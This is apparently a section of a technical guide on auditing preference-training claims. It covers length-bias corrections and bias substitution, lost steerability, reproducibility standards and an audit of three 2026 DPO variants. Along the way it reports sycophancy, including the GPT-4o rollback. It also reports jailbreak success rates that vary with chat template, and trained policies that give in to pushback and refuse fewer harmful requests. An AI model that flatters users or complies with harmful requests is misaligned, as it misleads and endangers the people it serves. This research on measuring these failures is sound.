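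Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any spurious trait other than the target changed. A trait is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the other traits are fixed.

| True quality | No other spurious trait changes | Another spurious trait changes |
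|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The same method can also belong in different cells when researchers fit it on different audit sets, such as one labeled by people and one labeled by a language model.

The right-hand column covers any change in another spurious trait, including a reduction. If a length correction improved answers and also made the policy less sycophantic, it would count as a contaminated success under this scheme. A lab should therefore report the direction and size of each trait's change along with the label.

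### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To look for bias substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward came from a public reward model, minus a penalty of λ points for every 100 tokens. They used three values of λ with four seeds each, which made 12 runs, and tested every policy after 600 steps:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
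|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped after pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

AUROC is the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The strongest penalty made answers 17% shorter and left accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, steady, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points. A lab that tracked only length and MMLU would have called this penalty a success. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy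 or calibration, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage.

The evidence that the length penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that it moved a bias from length to confidence. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Only 4 of the extra 19 points came from higher confidence, and the other 15 came from more wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models give higher scores to confident answers and lower scores to hedged ones, and a length penalty also discourages hedging. They did not check whether reward for confidence drove the change in these runs. Regressing reward on confidence among answers of equal length to the same prompt would help to test this.

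The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one training set. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from noise.

Sycophancy did not change significantly, although a correlation between length and endorsement suggested that it might. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. A reward for brevity could therefore favor endorsement. Since such a correlation need not lead to a measurable side effect, a lab needs to test for each side effect directly.

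### Overcorrecting for length

A correction can also remove something useful without moving a bias anywhere. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested two published length corrections on WebGPT. One balanced the training data by length, as Singhal and colleagues had done, and the other, ODIN, used separate outputs for length and quality. They trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare each with a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model:

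| Reward model | Average tokens | Wins | Losses | Wins where length matters | Losses where length matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% | 20% | 56% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% | 26% | 40% |
| Adaptive correction | 228 | 37% | 28% | 40% | 30% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Balancing the data made answers shorter than the SFT model's, which averaged 198 tokens, and the policy lost far more often than it won. ODIN lost slightly more often than it won overall because of prompts where length matters. On the others, it won 30% and lost 22%. Bu and colleagues' own method, the adaptive correction, predicts from the prompt how much length should count. It did better on both kinds of prompt while still shortening answers from the uncorrected policy's 261 tokens.

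These results fit overcorrection, but they don't rule out bias substitution, because the team did not measure confidence, sycophancy or other traits in the trained policies. A lab would respond differently to each, because overcorrection may call for a weaker penalty, while a substituted bias may need its own correction.

### Why an audit set can't show where the bias went

Two labs could use the same corrected reward model with different SFT models. In the first lab, the SFT model's longest answers mostly ramble, so training against length removes rambling and improves quality. In the second, the longest answers mostly explain things properly, so the same training removes explanations. Because the labs share a corrected reward model and an audit set, every score on that set is identical. Grading each audit answer perfectly wouldn't reveal the difference between the labs, because it lies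 in answers that the audit set doesn't contain.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple model in which the reward adds up length, confidence and true quality, and the traits of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution. Removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's average for any other trait *j* by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\, j)}{\beta}$$

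where the covariance describes the starting model's own answers and β is the price of moving away from that model. With β = 1 and a covariance of −0.5 between length and quality, quality rises by 0.5. With a covariance of +0.5, it falls by 0.5. Nothing about the audit set appears in the formula. By varying only the starting model, the proof produces a successful correction, a contaminated success, a harmful substitution and an overcorrection, all with the same audit scores.

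The proof shows only that such cases exist, so audit scores may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies performed after PPO. The theorem also has an exception when the audit answers come from the starting model, since researchers can then reweight them to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely produces.

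An audit can also mislead by pooling answers to different prompts. Training mostly compares answers to the same prompt, so bias among those answers does the most harm. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the reward models went from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher.

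They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval, the correction lowered the length-controlled win rate slightly below parity for two reward models and raised it slightly above parity for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model. Most of these effects are small, and picking from 64 answers is a rougher test than training. But the pooled correlation suggested that the correction had worked almost perfectly, and it did not show which reward models would get worse.

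### Thirty published corrections and a proposed test

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the new retests. Twelve report better policies but don't measure enough other traits to rule out that the correction moved the bias to one of them. The published results of the other 13 don't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained policy. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although a length correction is likely to affect it.

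None of them therefore has enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded by the survey's standard. Still, the 12 with better policies may well include clean successes, and a user who cares only about overall quality might accept a small shift in tone.

The proposed test compares trained policies instead of audit scores:

1. Train one policy briefly with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, or use each reward to pick the best of many answers.
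2. Measure the change in true quality with a test or judge unrelated to the reward.
3. Measure other traits in the new answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
4. Report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but acts on training like doubling β.
5. Repeat the comparison from at least two unrelated starting models.

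If quality falls, the lab can also try weaker versions of the correction. If a half-strength penalty improves the policy, the full penalty was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction probably removed something that readers valued.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the change in quality and the changes in other spurious traits are enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, because those changes define the cells of the table. The assumptions are harder to meet, because the lab needs a list of the traits that count as spurious and a trustworthy measure of true quality, which open-ended tasks lack. The proof also requires bounded rewards and traits, no trait that merely duplicates others, and a technical condition called feature realizability. In practice, the lab must also allow for noise, because no measured change is exactly zero.

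Even then, the test covers only the averages of the listed traits. If half of the answers became more confident and the other half less so, the average might not change. The lab can conclude at most that no bias moved to anything it measured.

### Losing the ability to take another view

Some side effects don't appear in ordinary answers. A cooking assistant may suggest meat dishes by default and still be useful to a vegan, as long as it changes its suggestions when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether training towards one view weakens this ability, which the paper calls steerability.

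They used questions about everyday decisions on which cultures differ, each with two reasonable answers. One set, for example, contrasts individual choice with loyalty to the group. For each of six such contrasts, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which made 12 runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from preferences on Llama-3.1. At each checkpoint, they asked held-out questions in three ways: without naming a view, with an instruction to follow one side, and with a request to identify which answer matched a described view.

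With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions. As training continued, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. Steerability, the ability to follow such instructions, also fell with DPO and reinforcement learning, and fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. When the models failed, it was usually because they didn't identify which answer belonged to the other side. Less often, they identified it but didn't choose it. Steerability fell later when the models answered in their own words, so a test with only open answers could have missed the early decline.

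The usual KL-regularized objective helps explain why one view takes over the default answers. If every answer on one side earns at least Δ more reward than every answer on the other, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the higher-reward side by at least $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000, so a slight preference in the data can lead the policy to choose that side almost every time.

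Brief further training can restore lost steerability. Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama-3.1 models, whose steerability was near zero, and trained them to recognize which answer matched which view. Steerability rose above 90% on held-out questions, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. Some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks, because the recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions. The study's training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas deployed models are trained with many aims. The study therefore shows that training can cause this loss of steerability, but not how much current products have lost.

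### The GPT-4o rollback

A side effect can also reach a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model openly sycophantic, as The AI Downside's *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026) recounts. The blog attributes sycophancy in general to human feedback, because people rate agreement and praise highly. If so, a developer that judged an update by user ratings alone could mistake sycophancy for an improvement.

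Because a rollback removes every change in the update at once, it can't show which component was responsible.

### A results table for D and L

The lab in the running example can trace each side effect to D, to L or to the two together, because it already has all four combinations. It adds a fifth run, in which a length penalty brings the answers of the full pipeline back to about their old length. The figures are invented, like the rest of the example:

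| Measure | Old pipeline | L only | D only | D and L | D and L with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, original judge | 30% | 31% | 36% | 42% | 40% |
| Average length in characters | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 2,100 | 1,600 |
| Factual questions right, of 1,000 | 312 | 314 | 334 | 336 | 290 |
| Factual questions wrong | 448 | 451 | 576 | 584 | 640 |
| Factual questions unanswered | 240 | 235 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
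| Accuracy on questions that all five answered | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 36% |
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Correct answers dropped after pushback | 22% | 23% | 30% | 31% | 31% |
| Checkable instructions followed | 61% | 62% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| Harmful requests refused | 94% | 94% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Harmless requests refused | 9% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Steerable to either side | 88% | 87% | 84% | 75% | 74% |
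| General knowledge, multiple choice | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

D causes most of the side effects. With either loss, D makes the policy answer more questions, give in to pushback more often and refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. The drop in steerability comes mainly from an interaction between D and L, since L lowers steerability by 1 point on the old dataset and by 9 points on D. The length penalty lowers the win rate by only 2 points and leaves general knowledge unchanged, but the policy gets 46 fewer factual questions right and its calibration worsens.

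Some of these differences could be chance, so the lab needs to run several seeds for each version. It should also decide in advance how large a loss it would accept in each row. If it would not release a model that refuses only 84% of harmful requests, D is not ready for release, even with a 12-point gain in win rate.

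## Auditing and reproducing a published claim

A reader outside the lab can't repeat most of these checks without the lab's files. With the right ones, an auditor can rerun the evaluation, retrain the models, or test the claim on another base model or dataset:

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss | What the lab must release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the evaluation | Unequal prompts or sampling budgets, faulty answer extraction, judge bias, length effects, memorized tests | Lucky training seeds, badly tuned baselines, undisclosed differences in training | Checkpoints of the new model and the baseline; both models' answers and verdicts on every test item; sampling settings, chat template and extractor; judge prompt and dated version; test version |
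| Retrain from the released code | Lucky seeds, weak tuning, settings chosen on the test, a second change made along with the component | Bugs that the code repeats, effects peculiar to one base model | All of the above, plus code with its dependencies, configurations and seeds of every run, training-data version, starting checkpoint, validation scores of rejected settings |
| Try another model or dataset | Gains that need one model's pretraining, one dataset or one test | The reason why a gain fails to carry over | All of the above, plus the rule for choosing settings on a new model |

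### Rerunning the evaluation

The easiest way to audit a claim is to use the models' stored answers. With both models' answers to all 805 prompts, anyone can apply another judge, compare answers of similar length, or calculate the paired standard error. Published averages alone don't allow these checks. Podstawski could not test two of 24 published results for significance because the paper that reported them gave neither a standard deviation nor the number of runs.

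An auditor who has checkpoints can also generate new answers in a single set-up, as Tu and colleagues did for seven models. The dispute over the baseline in *Spurious Rewards* remained unresolved because Chandak and colleagues knew of no such checkpoints.

The release has to include settings that look trivial. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with Meta's recommended chat template and 85% with the default template of a popular software library. With Meta's template, success fell to 71% when they stored the model's weights at 8-bit precision. Without a system message it was 47%. A researcher could reasonably have chosen any of these settings.

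### When the judge disappears

A lab can archive its own models but usually not a company's judge. Earlier results for SimPO on Arena-Hard v0.1 relied on gpt-4-1106-preview, which OpenAI has since retired. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, therefore used GPT-4.1 to rejudge the checkpoints that SimPO's developers had released. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also reports GPT-4.1 scores on Arena-Hard v0.1, apparently for the same checkpoints and with the same reference model, GPT-4-0314:

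| Model | Qu and colleagues | *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.4 | 3.9 |
| CPO | 22.4 | 12.8 |
| SimPO | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| IPO | 13.4 | 20.6 |
| KTO | 10.3 | 17.6 |

DPO lowers the SFT model's score by 10.1 points in one column and raises it by 16.5 in the other. The judge's retirement explains why neither column is comparable with older scores, but not why the two columns disagree. The teams may have used different chat templates, output limits or ways of turning verdicts into scores. Comparing their stored answers would narrow this down. If the two sets of SFT answers look alike, the difference probably comes from the judging.

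When the judge model changes, a lab has to rescore the baseline as well as the new model. Otherwise it may subtract the old judge's 30% from the new judge's 42% and attribute to training a difference that came from changing the judge. If a company announces a retirement date for the old judge, the lab can score the same answers with both judges before then. An open-weight judge that judges well enough avoids the problem, since anyone can keep a copy.

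### Reading the code and retraining

Retraining with new seeds tests whether a gain is reproducible. But running the same code repeats its bugs, so an auditor who reran the faulty SFT baselines described earlier would have reproduced their low scores. An auditor can catch such bugs by reading the code or by retraining the baseline with independent software.

Podstawski read the released code of several papers that use language models to classify items in networks. One team's code selected the learning rate and another setting by test-set accuracy. When Podstawski reconstructed that step for simpler models, it raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most, so the effect may be small here, though it could be different for the full method. Another team's code retrained a model on the true labels of items from the test pool, which could be much more serious.

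Baselines copied from other papers are another risk. In one table, all 32 baseline scores in a block matched an earlier paper's, and Podstawski found no statement that they came from it. Copying is unsafe because scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. Two papers reported GraphGPT scores of 94.23% and 81.76% on the same dataset with the same train/test split.

Podstawski often could not tell whether the released code had produced the published tables. A lab can remove that doubt by recording the exact code version with each set of answers it stores.

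### Trying another model or dataset

A gain can appear with every seed and still depend on one base model, as happened with the random-reward gains on Qwen2.5-Math. Testing another model family reveals that dependence, but only if the auditor retunes the method. The main setting in Qu and colleagues' method worked best at 0.40 on Llama 3 and 0.35 on Qwen3. Using 0.40 on Qwen3 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 18.9%. An auditor who copied the Llama 3 value could have mistaken poor tuning for a failure of the method.

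### Three reporting standards

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for RLVR that also suits other kinds of training. It has three parts:

1. Test both models with the same sampling budget, plot accuracy against the number of samples, and report at least three seeds with their spread.
2. Report unanswered questions, accuracy on shared questions and calibration. If an LLM judge scores the answers, score them again with several judge prompts and report how much the result moves.
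3. Search the training data for test questions where possible, run partial-prompt probes of several lengths, and include at least one test that shows no sign of memorization.

It is unclear from the standard whether the three seeds are for training or only for evaluation. Even three training seeds are few. If the standard deviation of scores across seeds is 2 points, three runs per recipe give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.6 points, but often miss smaller ones.

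In their guidelines for research on attacks and defenses, Beyer and colleagues ask for full test sets instead of improvised subsets, documented templates and numerical precision, equal attack budgets or equal success rates, and several judges with some checking by hand. They also want researchers to sample answers as a deployed chatbot would, instead of always taking the most probable token. Anyone who reports that a defense blocks harmful requests should also report how often it refuses harmless ones.

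The third standard is a conference's general checklist. NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist Guidelines* cover reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, and the conference rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist. NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing code but doesn't require it, even for its 2026 track on reproducibility. In its older *Reproducibility Checklist*, from 2021, NAACL asks for the validation score behind each test score, which can help readers notice when a team chose its settings using the test results.

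The first two standards would make scores more trustworthy, but neither requires ablations or equal tuning of baselines. The lab in the running example could follow both and still credit D with points that came from L. Podstawski addresses part of this problem by recommending that researchers tune low-compute baselines with the same budget as the new method, choose settings only on validation data, mark copied scores, and test every model on the same items. A claim about one component also needs a run without that component, tuned as carefully as the full pipeline.

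### The case against heavier requirements

Beyer and colleagues raise the main objections themselves. A standard attack on a language model can take 256,000 forward passes for a single prompt, so larger test sets could exclude university groups and slow everyone down. Small tests are often enough when an effect is large, and one team needed only 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often. A well-chosen set of 100 questions can also approximate a model's score on the more than 15,000 in MMLU. Beyer and colleagues also point out that computer vision advanced quickly despite flawed metrics.

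They reply that small, inconsistent tests shift work to later researchers, who have to rerun every baseline on their own subset. As a compromise, they propose publishing each benchmark with a small fixed development set for quick experiments and expecting the full set for headline claims. They admit that reviewers might come to accept the small set as sufficient. Tu and colleagues also concede that their standard takes more resources, but consider this necessary when results will be used to justify deployment.

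The strength of the cost objection depends on the experiment. Qu and colleagues' main training runs each took under two hours on four GPUs, so five seeds for each of two methods would take under 80 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each ablation of ScaleRL, so ten runs of that size would take 160,000. Requiring five seeds for every paper would therefore favor rich laboratories in large-scale reinforcement learning, but would be affordable for many papers on DPO.

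Most of the release requirements take little work at any scale. A lab already has its answers, judge prompts and configurations, and it can state how many variants it tried. Reporting that number limits the advantage of rich labs, which can train many variants and publish the best. The requirements needn't delay publication either, because a lab can publish a single-seed result immediately if it labels it as such.

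Beyer and colleagues want conferences to make such guidelines mandatory, with separate rules for each subfield, and want reviewers to reject papers that ignore them. Separate rules seem right for attribution too, because a theory paper has no baseline to tune.

### An audit of three papers from 2026

GAW-PO (Dutulescu et al.), LSC-DPO (Qu et al.) and MixDPO (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*) are variants of DPO, each from a 2026 paper. "Unreported" in the table means only that the paper doesn't give the item. The survey of 30 bias corrections found that such gaps are common.

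| | GAW-PO | LSC-DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed cause | Choosing which rejected tokens to penalize less | Adjusting β by feedback during training | Using SFT instead of DPO on pairs with nearly equal ratings |
| Ablations | Equal and random token weights | Preset β schedules, eight targets | Close pairs trained with DPO, dropped, or trained with SFT |
| Baseline tuning | Mostly published or default settings; DPO also at seven values of β | Shared learning rate; DPO at five values of β on Llama | Mostly released checkpoints; equal learning-rate search on a smaller dataset |
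| Model families | Olmo 3 | Llama 3, Qwen3 | Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 |
| Length | Unreported | Length-controlled win rates; average lengths unreported | Length-controlled win rates; average lengths unreported |
| Judge | None; tests with known answers | GPT-4 on one dataset; version for AlpacaEval unreported | GPT-4.1, dated version |
| Seeds | Three, possibly for evaluation only | Training seeds unreported | Training seeds unreported |
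| Side effects | 11 ability tests; calibration and sycophancy unreported | Six ability tests and harmlessness; calibration and sycophancy unreported | Six ability tests; calibration and sycophancy unreported |
| Released material | Code, recipes, filtered data, evaluation set-up; checkpoints and answers unreported | Code; checkpoints and answers unreported | Public starting models and data; own code, checkpoints and answers unreported |

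GAW-PO tests its claimed cause with the best control, the equal weights described earlier. More than half of its average 2-point lead over equal weights comes from one coding test, HumanEval+, where equal weights scored 62.4% and GAW-PO scored 75.4%. Its average lead on the other ten tests is 1.0 point.

Dutulescu and colleagues tried equal weights only at β = 0.002, which worked best for GAW-PO out of seven values. Equal weights fell below the SFT model's 68.8% on HumanEval+, so they may need a larger β. Testing that would take about 40 GPU-hours per run. The paper's three seeds may not reflect separate training runs, because the SFT model's scores also vary across seeds, and nobody retrained that model.

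LSC-DPO addresses a known feature of DPO. The implied rewards of a pair's two answers differ by $\beta m$, where $m$ is the difference between their log-probability ratios. As $\beta m$ grows, the pair has less influence on training. After each batch $k$, once the control has started, LSC-DPO changes β to keep $\beta m$ near a target $z^*$:

$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k \exp\big[-\eta\,(\beta_k m_k - z^*)\big]$$

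Here $m_k$ is the batch's average margin and η sets the speed of adjustment. With β = 0.01, a margin of 65, a target of 0.4 and η = 0.1, the rule lowers β by 2.5%.

On Llama 3, LSC-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 19.2% to 22.7%. The raw win rate rose by almost as much, so response length is unlikely to explain the gain. To test whether feedback mattered, Qu and colleagues changed β on fixed schedules between the same starting and final values. The best fixed schedule reached 20.3%, which leaves 2.4 points of the gain attributable to feedback.

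That remainder is fragile. Qu and colleagues first narrowed the range of targets on separate data, which is good practice, but their headline results use the target that scored highest on AlpacaEval for each model. The neighboring targets on Llama scored 20.9% and 21.1%, less than a point above the best fixed schedule. On MT-Bench, which they did not use to choose the target, LSC-DPO tied with two baselines on Llama and led by 0.2 points on Qwen.

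A smaller constant β could also explain the improvement. DPO did best at β = 0.01, the smallest value tried, and ended that run with $\beta m$ at about 0.65. To hold $\beta m$ at 0.4 with the same margin, LSC-DPO would have to lower β to about 0.006. Running ordinary DPO at β = 0.005 next would help test this explanation and take little compute.

MixDPO's ablation is well designed because the three versions share the same DPO stage and differ only in how they treat the close pairs. Another experiment, which the paper presents as a test of noisy ratings, is also good evidence. The team swapped the closest tenth of pairs with the next closest tenth, so SFT used the wrong pairs. The length-controlled win rate on Llama fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, below DPO's 9.4%. The choice of pairs clearly mattered, but the swap also sent the closest pairs back to DPO, where they may do harm.

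The headline result is less secure. MixDPO beat DPO by 19.9 points in raw win rate but by only 5.1 after length control, and on Arena-Hard it scored 16.6% to DPO's 20.4%. Of the paper's 16 standard errors, 14 match the formula for 805 win-or-loss verdicts. For MixDPO's 36.65% win rate on Llama, the formula gives 1.70 points, but the paper lists 0.92, which would fit a win rate of about 7%. This could be a copying error, and the stored verdicts would show which figure is right.

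### The claim the lab can make

The lab's draft credited D and L with a gain of 12 points. Its evidence supports this claim instead:

> Replacing our old preference data with D and the DPO loss with L raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 30% to 42%. We trained each version once, starting from the same SFT model. D alone added 6 points with a judge related to the model that generated D, and 3 with an unrelated judge. Adding L to D brought another 6 points with the related judge, but 4.4 of them came with longer answers and the other 1.6 could be chance. The new pipeline refused 84% of harmful requests, down from 94%. On 1,000 factual questions, it gave 24 more right answers and 136 more wrong ones. We tried ten settings for L and kept the old defaults for DPO.

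The cheapest next run is the rescoring suggested earlier, having the unrelated judge score the 1,610 stored answers from the two policies trained with L. If D with L scores 40% under that judge, against 34% for D alone, L's gain doesn't depend on the related judge, though length may still explain most of it. If D with L scores 35%, the lab should withdraw the claim for L before paying for new seeds.

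If the gain remains, the lab should train D with and without L once more, using a new seed. With the seed variation assumed earlier, the standard error of L's effect would fall from 3.3 points to 2.6, and an average gain of 6 points would be more than twice that error.
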